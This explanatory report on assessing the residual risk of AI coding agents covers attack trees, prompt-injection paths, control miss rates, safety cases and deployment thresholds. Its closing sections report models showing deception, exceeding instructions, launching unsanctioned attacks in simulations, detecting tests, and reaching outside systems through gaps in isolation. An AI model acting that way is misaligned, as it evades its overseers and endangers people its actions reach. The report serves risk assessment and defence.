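Williams and colleagues also tried the method on about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, using another model to simulate the results of tool calls. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and similar past calls, its results were realistic enough that a model asked to identify the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. When they replayed sessions with the same model that had produced them, the misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a coding agent's exposure, but it measured the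 agent's behaviour and not the miss rate of the controls around it.

Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. Grading errors also matter more as failures become rarer. If the true failure rate is 1 per 100,000 conversations, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 adds about 10 false cases per 100,000, ten times as many as the real ones.

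### Changes that no interval covers

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation when the same system faces more cases of the same kind, but not for changes to the system. In Yang's study, the intervals for the miss rates of the two versions of the Sonnet judge are about 2% to 6% and 14% to 20%, so a team that tested one version and deployed the other could have a miss rate far outside the interval it calculated. Zhao counts the system prompt, filters and routing as part of the tested system along with the model, and recommends stating in advance which changes require a new assessment.

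A new kind of task can have the same effect. In Yang's largest collection, the interval for the rule layer's miss rate is about 4% to 9%, but the miss rate in the cloud collection is 52.9%. Testing more actions from the largest collection would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to the cloud result.

An adaptive attacker deliberately changes which cases the system faces. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such faults hardly affect reliability in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds one can trigger it every day.

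If the first Shade attacker made 200 independent attempts in each scenario, the interval around its 2.68% success rate against Claude Opus 5 would be about 2.3% to 3.1%, far below the 90.93% success rate of the stronger version of the attacker.

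## Attack trees and related risk models

Most of the tests described so far measure one kind of attack or one set of controls. An attacker often has to complete several steps to cause harm, and can choose between several ways of doing each. An attack tree diagrams these steps and alternatives so that an analyst can combine estimates for the parts into an estimate for the whole attack.

### Goals, alternatives and joint steps

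*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the method with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is at the top, with four ways to achieve it below: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it is easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR node. To overhear the combination, the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so those two steps form an AND node.

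The analyst gives each of the lowest nodes a value and works upwards. For costs, an OR node takes the value of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. In Schneier's invented figures for opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If better pay raised the price of the bribe to $80,000, the attacker would switch to another method that costs $60,000, so the countermeasure would add only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

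Nodes can also hold probabilities. If two independent steps succeed with probabilities a and b, the rules are

AND: ab

OR: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose an attacker can reach a goal by completing both A and B, or by completing C alone, and that A, B and C succeed 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. A and B both succeed 10% of the time, so if the attacker tries both routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

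When steps have to happen in order, the analyst still multiplies their probabilities, but the second probability must be the chance that the second step succeeds given that the first has.

*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) formally defines an attack tree as a set of possible attacks, each of which is a collection of basic steps. Trees that look different are equivalent if they describe the same attacks. The definition ignores the order of the steps, and later researchers added an ordered version of AND.

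Mauw and Oostdijk also showed that an analyst can safely calculate a value from the bottom up only if the answer stays the same when "A and either B or C" is rewritten as "A and B, or A and C". The cost of the cheapest attack meets this condition, but the cost of defending against every attack does not. Suppose it costs $5 to block any one of the three steps. The first form gives a total of $5, because blocking A stops every attack. The second form gives $10, because it adds $5 for each pair and so counts the cost of blocking A twice.

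*Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) added nodes for defences to attack trees, and these nodes can have further attacks below them. In the paper's example, a company hires a security guard to protect its data centre. The guard carries keys to every room, so an intruder may try to bribe or rob the guard, and the company installs cameras in response. Ordinary attack trees cannot represent such exchanges, in which a new defence creates a new way in.

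### An attack–defence tree for a medical assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) applies attack–defence trees to a medical assistant built on a language model. The assistant is a representative design, not a particular product. It answers questions from patients and clinicians, consults health records and calls outside tools. Nagaraja and Bahsi built one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them.

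Most paths start with preconditions, such as a stolen login, followed by an execution step, such as prompt injection. Defences can make either part harder. For example, stronger authentication makes accounts harder to take over, and input filters make injection harder. The defended step stays in the tree with a higher difficulty.

To measure difficulty, Nagaraja and Bahsi used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Its exploitability score is

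E = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor has a few fixed values. An attack gets the maximum score of 3.89 if it works over a network, has low complexity, and needs no special privileges or user action. Changing its complexity to high reduces the score to 2.22. For each step in the tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi borrowed the values of a closely matching published vulnerability or, where none existed, adapted those of a comparable flaw.

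Nagaraja and Bahsi gave each set of alternatives its highest score, because an attacker can choose the easiest option. They gave each set of joint or ordered steps its lowest score, because the hardest step limits the attacker. The prompt injection path has five alternative preconditions with scores from 2.07 to 3.89, so together they score 3.89. The execution step also scores 3.89, and so does the whole path. They then added 3.60 for the impact on patients' care and rounded up to an overall score of 7.5 out of 10.

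They recalculated the path with four sets of controls. Their cost levels run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high) and cover engineering work, infrastructure, operations and disruption to users.

| Controls | Preconditions | Execution | Whole path | Overall score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden the easiest precondition | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
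| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden the execution step only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Hardening one precondition helped least, because the attacker could use another. Adding human approval to the hardened preconditions did not lower the path score further, because the preconditions already limited it. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a useful warning against adding a second control for a reduction already achieved, although they still value approval as a last safeguard for high-impact actions.

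The best place to spend money depended on the path. On a second path, where attackers manipulate the software that assigns tasks to the model and its tools, hardening only the execution step lowered the score to 1.62, the same score as hardening every precondition.

### Why an exploitability score is not a probability

The CVSS weights describe how easy an attack is, not how often it succeeds. The score is not tied to a time period or a number of attempts, so a drop from 3.89 to 1.62 does not mean that 58% fewer attacks would succeed. Rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1 would not change that.

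The overall score adds impact to exploitability, so it isn't an expected loss either, which would multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Under this formula, an almost impossible attack on patients' care would still score about 3.6.

For human approval, the score can be far from a measured rate. Requiring approval lowers the execution score from 2.22 to 1.62 however carefully the person reads the request. A team whose reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would get the same reduction as a team with careful reviewers. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave logs, alerts and regular key changes out of the score and treat them as additional measures, because they limit the damage without making any attack harder.

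The scores also have many ties, with 13 of the 15 main branches in the three trees scoring 7.5 before any controls are added. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks they modelled are easy to carry out over a network, and that they gave every goal one severe kind of impact. They describe the scores as mainly a tool for ranking and comparison, and warn that two paths with equal scores may carry different risks. Because of the ties, the starting scores do little to rank the branches, so the changes after adding controls are more informative.

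One of the scoring rules could make a system look safer than it is. The complexity of the execution step depends on a majority vote among the preconditions, and a tie counts as high complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this conservative, but high complexity lowers the exploitability score, and an attacker can still choose the easy precondition. The rule does not change the path scores in the table.

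### Probabilities estimated by experts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to estimate actual probabilities and losses. Their December 2025 method comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks in which the attacker uses AI. It therefore concerns misuse of a model rather than attacks on a coding agent, but it combines steps much as an attack tree does:

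annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first choose a scenario made up of a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their example categories give 560 combinations, so they use historical data and expert advice to select a few representative ones. They then split the attack into steps that an expert can estimate, and set a no-AI baseline for each step.

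Experts next judge how much AI would change each estimate. They pick a task from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and suppose it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete the step. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty links benchmark results to probabilities.

The experts follow a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They make separate estimates, discuss their reasons and revise their answers, but they do not have to agree. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value is in the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

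Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each answer from the experts and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The result is a range of possible annual losses. Each draw uses one expert's distributions for every step, so an expert who gives high estimates throughout produces some draws with very high totals. Such draws would be rarer if each step used a different expert.

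That range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average values, not year-to-year variation. Murray and colleagues warn that it probably understates total risk when a few rare attacks cause enormous losses.

A language model also serves as an estimator, because few people are experts in both AI and a particular risk. The model analyses the benchmark task, proposes a range, criticises its own reasoning and gives a final probability. It does this five times, each time in the role of a different cybersecurity specialist, and the average of the five probabilities is the estimate. Its instructions include a statement that it has been overconfident in the past.

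In validation tests, the model's estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and changed sensibly when the attacker or the defences did. They closely followed the trend in estimates from one of two groups of human experts. Estimates based on two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These results suggest that the estimates are consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. Five roles played by one model also provide much less independent evidence than five people would, since even different models tend to make the same mistakes.

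### When branches share a weakness

Suppose an attacker has two routes to a goal. Both need the same first step, which succeeds half the time, and each then needs a different second step, which also succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds, there is a 75% chance that at least one second step does too, so the attacker reaches the goal 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of the time. The OR rule gives 43.75%, because it treats the routes as independent, each with a 25% chance of working, even though both fail if the first step fails.

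The two answers differ because the probability rules fail Mauw and Oostdijk's rewriting test. Here the mistake overstates the risk, but multiplying probabilities understates it when an attacker must get past two layers that share a weakness, as with the common-cause failures discussed earlier.

Shared steps are also hard to handle in large trees. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) explains that a bottom-up calculation cannot detect when a step also appears in a neighbouring branch. It proves that even finding the smallest successful attack in such a tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree.

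Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules mostly avoid this problem, because counting the same step twice does not change the highest or lowest score. But under these rules, ten equally risky routes get the same score as one. If ten independent routes each had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried them all would succeed about 65% of the time, but the highest value would still be 10%.

Murray and colleagues calculate shared steps directly, and can add a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a separate part of their risk model. The model leaves out some other dependencies, such as the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, even though a higher chance would probably attract more of them. They also identify a possible common cause in the evidence, because every estimate that relies on benchmark tests will be too low if those tests fail to bring out an AI model's full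 abilities. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other in the risk model.

### Missing branches and unreliable numbers

Schneier recommended passing a draft tree to other people, possibly over several months, so they could add attacks. He accepted that everyone might still overlook one. Leaving out a branch has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. If the known routes have a combined 1% chance of success and a forgotten route has a 5% chance, the true total is about 6%. Better controls on the known routes could reduce the calculated risk to almost nothing while lowering the true risk by at most one percentage point.

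Nagaraja and Bahsi take their threats from established catalogues and a review of each part of the system, which helps with known kinds of attack but less with new ones. Models like Murray and colleagues' can include a "leak" term for unlisted causes. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they may have missed some paths. They also note that an expert answering a broad question can allow for routes missing from the model, but much of that allowance disappears when the attack is split into small steps and the questions become narrow.

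The numbers may also be poorly calibrated, so that events given a 20% chance do not happen about 20% of the time. Murray and colleagues ran a small check on their review process by falsifying three of twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario. They warned the expert reviewer that some values might be false, but not which ones. The reviewer questioned all three. In one case, they had raised the best guess from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%.

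This suggests that a reviewer can catch large errors, but it involved only one person and did not compare any estimate with the outcomes of real attacks. The original estimates for those three steps also carried warnings that the source material was weak. Small errors compound when an attack has many steps. If an expert's estimates are 20% too high at each of ten steps, their product will be about six times the correct value. A Monte Carlo simulation won't correct this, because it starts from the same estimates.

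Nagaraja and Bahsi avoid asking experts for probabilities, but they must still judge which published flaw resembles each step. Those flaws come from other software, and some attacks on language models have no close equivalent. Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores also aren't predictions of how often attacks succeed, so a count of real attacks could not show whether the scores were well calibrated.

### Ranking controls without trusting the total

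Defenders of attack trees reply that the diagrams can be useful even if the total is unreliable. Schneier's example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, but his tree contained much easier ways to read a message, such as recording what the user typed. Longer keys would therefore add little protection, and that conclusion does not depend on precise probabilities.

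*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weak point in a model of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can run shell commands. In one scenario, a malicious customer tries to make a software developer's agent leak other customers' records. The attacker must both redirect the agent and get the data out. A sandbox with no network access left the risk at 9, or "very high", because the agent could still send messages through channels outside the sandbox. Adding controls on those channels lowered the risk to 3, or "moderate". The ratings are based on expert judgement, but the gap in the sandbox's coverage results from the system's design and doesn't depend on them.

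Van hamme and colleagues also combine likelihoods by taking the highest and lowest values, and concede that this may understate the risk when several moderate paths interact. They therefore recommend looking at all feasible paths as well as the easiest one. They argue that the structure makes gaps easier to repair, because an analyst who learns of a new technique can see which goals it affects.

Unreliable numbers can still put controls in the wrong order. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the ranking usually stays the same, but errors that differ between controls can reverse it. For example, Claude Code's reviewer has a much higher miss rate after vague requests than after requests that state their limits, so it might rank above or below another control depending on which rate the tree uses. Murray and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies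 each input to see which ones affect the result most. This can show where more testing would be worthwhile.

No published attack tree for coding agents appears to use measured miss rates. The OpenClaw model is the closest in subject, and Van hamme and colleagues suggest using red-team results and operational logs to improve its estimates. Some suitable measurements exist. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026, a different Yang from the two cited earlier) reports how often attacks succeeded at different stages. Attempts to send data out succeeded 95.5% of the time against an agent based on Gemini and 38.5% of the time against one based on Qwen.

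A tree with ordered steps would also need each control's miss rate on the actions that earlier controls let through. Han's study of agent defences measured one such rate, which was how often the agent software failed to stop an attack after the model had complied with it. But Han tuned the attack to produce a mix of outcomes, so the rate would not suit a tree that estimates risk in ordinary use.

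## Whether a safety case can justify a deployment threshold

Attack trees can help rank controls and red-team tests can measure them, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy, and a safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Whether a system is "safe enough" depends on the deployment threshold, which is the level of risk or performance that determines whether people may use it.

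### From the top claim to the evidence

Many recent safety cases for AI consist of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects those facts to the claim. A broad claim usually rests on several narrower sub-claims, each with its own argument and evidence.

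*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety case whose top claim is that deploying a model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. That claim follows only if two sub-claims are both true: that the model would not make attackers any better at conventional attacks in a realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

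An inability argument is a claim that the model can't do the harm in question. It can't be made for a coding agent with shell access, because the agent can delete files. The agent's safety case would need either a control argument, that the surrounding controls will prevent harm the agent could otherwise do, or a trustworthiness argument, that the agent won't try to do harm.

A company might claim, for example, that using a coding agent on its repositories with certain settings does not pose an unacceptable risk of lost or leaked data. Such a case could use these sub-claims:

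| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom attempts dangerous actions | Logs from a trial period | Reviewers may have overlooked some attempts |
| At least one control examines every dangerous action | Settings and records of skipped checks | Users may add allow rules later |
| The controls together miss fewer than 1 in 100 | Attacks on the assembled stack | An attacker may adapt |
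| The company can undo most of the damage | Practice runs with backups | Nobody can recall leaked data |

Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters, and record each one next to the claim it threatens. New evidence may refute a defeater, or the developers may change the system or the case so that the doubt no longer applies. A team worried about allow rules added later could lock the settings, or limit the claim to sessions without such rules. If nothing removes the doubt, it stays in the case as a residual risk, and whoever makes the decision has to accept or reject it.

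Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders also look for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. They suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much each could lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. More of the same tests can't repair a break in the logic. For instance, if the case above left out the risk of the agent sending data through an approved website, a larger test of the listed controls would not address that risk.

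### The risk in a claim and confidence in the claim

A claim can contain a probability, as in "the controls miss fewer than 1% of dangerous actions". Confidence is a separate probability that describes how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of a sunny day are wrong one time in twenty. The confidence in such a forecast is 95%.

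The same evidence gives less confidence in a stronger claim. Suppose a stack catches all 100 independent dangerous actions in a test, and the analyst considered every miss rate equally likely beforehand.

| Claim about the miss rate | Confidence after 100 catches |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | 95% |
| Below 1% | 64% |
| Below 0.1% | 10% |

A developer can claim a lower miss rate by accepting less confidence in the claim. If a report gives only the claimed miss rate, readers can't see this tradeoff.

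Doubt about the case can also matter more than the risk stated in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of a serious accident in the next year at no more than 1%, and has 95% confidence in that claim. If the claim is wrong, the case sets no limit on the risk. In the worst case the accident would then be certain, and the overall chance would be

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

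Reducing the claimed risk to 0.01% would lower this figure only to about 5%, whereas raising confidence to 99% would lower it to about 2%. A very small claimed risk therefore provides little assurance if the argument for it has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. The true risk is probably well below these worst cases, because a flawed safety case doesn't make an accident certain.

### Seven components at 99.3%

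A decision-maker needs confidence in the whole case, but the evidence bears on its parts. Barrett and colleagues examined how the two are related in a small fragment of the cyberattack case with seven components. They used two calculations from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. One multiplies the confidence in each component, and the other adds up the doubts. For 95% confidence overall, both required about 99.3% confidence in every component:

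0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

7 × 0.7% = 4.9% total doubt

Multiplying 95% confidence in each of the fragment's seven components would give only about 70% confidence overall. To reach 95% overall, each component would need about 99.3%, which Barrett and colleagues think would be very hard to achieve, especially for components that involve judgements about the future. A full safety case has many more parts than the fragment, and with seventy components, each would need about 99.93%.

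They caution that the result applies only when the claims are independent and all of them must be true. If seven claims were either all true or all false, 95% confidence in each would give 95% overall. Adding up the 5% doubt in each claim gives a lower limit of 65%, however the claims are related. Overall confidence therefore lies between 65% and 95%, and an analyst has to know how the claims depend on one another to narrow that range.

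Several different arguments for the same claim may also strengthen a case. Two independent arguments that each give 90% confidence would together give 99%, because the claim would lack support only if both failed. Stacking controls relies on the same reasoning, which is weaker when failures can share a cause. If both arguments rely on the same red-team test, for example, a flaw in the test undermines both. With a correlation of 0.4 between their failures, the combined confidence would be about 95%.

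To estimate the component figures, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds, with language models in place of the experts. They consider this more reproducible and potentially more transparent than asking people. It doesn't make the estimates accurate, though, and models that agree may share the same mistake. The same concern applies to the simulated specialists that Murray and colleagues used for attack probabilities. Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence is difficult to quantify, but that trying to do so can improve a safety case. The calculation is probably most useful for finding the weakest component.

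### A trial case for a coding agent

A sound safety case can still lead to a bad decision if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say this problem is increasingly caused by pressure to decide quickly and by AI-written documents that look coherent but that nobody has properly understood. They propose that decision-makers write a statement of why they understand the system and its safety case well enough, including what they don't understand and whether it matters. Decision-makers would then be tested on whether they can explain the case, reason from it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it.

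The researchers tried this on a fictional company that makes robots for workplaces shared with people and wants a coding agent to write the robots' software. They considered one harm, scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals. They chose it partly because Google DeepMind had already published a safety argument about scheming that could form part of the company's case.

They raised three timing problems. There is a delay between detecting bad behaviour and responding to it, the model's abilities may grow during the period a claim covers, and harmful code may already be in products customers have received. Because of the last problem, switching off the agent is a much weaker safeguard for robot software than for a test project.

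The team worked through what a decision-maker would need to understand, and this led them to change the system and the argument as well as the paperwork. But team members played the roles themselves and haven't yet given their tests to real decision-makers, so it is unknown whether the tests would prevent bad approvals.

The trial also exposed a practical obstacle for ordinary companies that use coding agents. They know their own repositories and settings, but the developer holds much of the evidence about the model. Barrett and colleagues say that customers would benefit from component safety cases, which they could build into their own control arguments, but that frontier developers do not currently make these available. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may update a model without the customer's control or knowledge. The customer's safety case may then describe an earlier version of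 the system.

### Where the limit comes from

Lee and colleagues include threshold-based risk acceptance among their patterns for safety cases. Under this pattern, a system with a risk score of 0.18 passes if the limit is 0.25. That result is reassuring only if the score is accurate enough and there is a good reason for setting the limit at 0.25.

If the score is a failure rate, its accuracy depends on the number of trials. Nine failures in 50 independent trials would give a rate of 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31%, so the true rate might well be over the limit. With 90 failures in 500 trials, the interval would be about 15% to 22%, and the system would pass comfortably. If the score comes from expert ratings instead, more trials won't help, and someone has to explain what a difference of 0.07 means in practice.

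Testing cannot show that 0.25 is the right limit, because that depends on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, who would suffer it and what they would gain. A developer who picks the limit after seeing the score can make almost any system pass. It therefore matters whether the limit comes from a tolerable rate of accidents, from the performance of whatever the system replaces, or from a judgement expressed in words.

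### Failure-probability bands in industry

The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown, and sets numerical bands for each level. For functions needed no more than once a year, the bands cover the probability of failure when the function is needed. For functions used more often or continuously, they cover the number of dangerous failures per hour.

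| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers can calculate the level they need from the accident rate they will tolerate. If a dangerous pressure surge happens once every ten years and the operator will tolerate one explosion every 5,000 years, the shutdown may fail at most once in 500 surges, which falls in level 2. Someone still has to choose the 5,000-year figure, but anyone can see and dispute that choice.

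For a coding agent, the same calculation has to start from the number of dangerous attempts, which has the poorest data. The hypothetical company introduced at the start, with 1,000 attempts a year and a joint miss rate of 1%, would have ten harmful actions a year. Its controls are needed far more than once a year, so the hourly bands would apply. Even level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, so ten a year is more than a hundred times the limit.

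A company wouldn't have to hold every control to that standard. IEC 61508 is mainly for systems whose failure could injure or kill people, while many mistakes by coding agents waste an afternoon's work. A looser limit would be reasonable for those mistakes, and a much stricter one for mistakes that affect customer records. The bands also don't account for attackers who look for cases where a control fails.

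Another option, which Barrett and colleagues call indirect assessment, is to rely on an industrial standard. If a standard sets how much design and testing work each level of risk requires, a developer can support a probability claim by showing that it followed the standard. ISO 26262 does this for car electronics, and DO-178C does it for aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

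### As safe as an average user

Anthropic used a relative standard when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure.

There is a good case for this standard. It compares auto mode with what many people would otherwise do, which is approve prompts with little attention or turn them off. In the study of 1,053 testers, human approval missed 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%, so rejecting auto mode because 11% is too high would leave many users less protected. A relative test also needs no estimate of exposure as long as both reviewers would face the same attempts, because the number of attempts cancels out. It also needs far fewer cases than proving a very low miss rate, because a difference this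 large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The objection is that users clicking through prompts are a weak comparator. On the tester study's figures, a classifier that missed 80% of dangerous commands would also have passed. Lee and colleagues note that AI systems often have to match human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. That applies here, since no one had shown that clicking through prompts was acceptably safe. The standard could also become easier to meet, because a worse classifier would count as safe enough if users grew more tired of prompts and caught fewer dangers.

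An average also combines people who need different protection. A developer who approves everything gains a lot from auto mode, while one who reads each command may gain little or lose some protection. The careful developer is most likely to lose protection on vague requests, where auto mode's miss rates were very high, but the independent testers didn't measure how users would have done on the same requests.

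The comparison also changes if agents attempt a larger number of dangerous actions in auto mode. At the rates in the tester study, attempts would have to rise almost eightfold before auto mode let through a greater number of dangerous actions than human approval does. An increase that large seems unlikely if the agents do the same work, but possible if a company starts running many agents overnight.

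Anthropic's evidence that auto mode is stronger than human approval is also narrower than its phrase "every measure" suggests. In the published results, only the tester study and the flagged sessions compare the two. The Apollo pilot compared the classifier before and after changes, and Trajectory Labs compared auto mode with bypassed checks and with Codex. Those last two tests provide evidence about auto mode's strength, but not about how it compares with a person.

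Anthropic sensibly advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so comparing auto mode with an average user isn't enough where an error would do the most harm. The alternative there is a reviewer who knows that the next command is important, and no published test compares auto mode with such a reviewer. Anthropic has a stricter rule for sending code or secrets to outsiders, which the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier can still fail to recognise a leak, despite this rule.

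The relative standard is a good reason to change the default for people who were clicking through prompts, but it does little to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to be tested again in each new setting. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, but the safety data it had published covered only Claude Code.

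### Thresholds expressed in words

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes describe a remaining risk as "very low". The phrase avoids false precision and lets a developer weigh evidence that doesn't reduce to a single number, such as an unexplained incident or an expert's doubts about a test. But two reviewers could both accept "very low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million, and neither would discover that they disagree. An outsider would also find it hard to show that the claim was wrong.

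OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is more detailed but still mostly qualitative. It sorts models into tiers by capability. For loss of control, the second of three tiers includes models that can hide flaws in software well enough to get them past expert review. OpenAI calls most of these loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It uses evaluations with preset performance levels to indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier, then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

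The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Those figures define how severe a harm has to be, but the framework sets no maximum probability for it. The figures are also far too high to cover most of the damage a coding agent might do. A deleted customer database that cost a company $10 million would be a disaster for it, but the loss would be well below $1 billion.

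Some of OpenAI's rules make the judgement more cautious. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification, much as a safety case records defeaters.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a release. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, and the safety decision then depended on whether those safeguards were sufficient, which is harder to judge than the model's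 abilities.

### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) added that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

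In a residual-risk estimate, these findings mostly concern exposure, because a model that oversteps its instructions attempts more dangerous actions, and a persistent one is more likely to try again after a control blocks it. Better sandboxes or classifiers might have stopped many of those attempts, but OpenAI's stated reasons concerned the model's behaviour.

OpenAI did not give a figure for the bar the model missed. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that, on the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This makes the bar harder to interpret, although the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which leaves some doubt about how it would behave elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell from the public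 reasons why one version passed and the next failed.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test. On the day it confirmed the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run of a frontier model. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

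### Release decisions and outside auditors

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

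OpenAI changes its mix of safeguards between stages. During research, it considers alignment, or training a model to behave as intended, too uncertain to rely on alone, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then provides less protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. It tests models for this stage partly by replaying records of work in Codex, and it generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-review.

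The document does include a numerical standard for one control. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. This covers only the time after someone gives the order, so it is not a limit on overall risk. In an incident on 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. Most of that delay had other causes, including the time people took to review the incident. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

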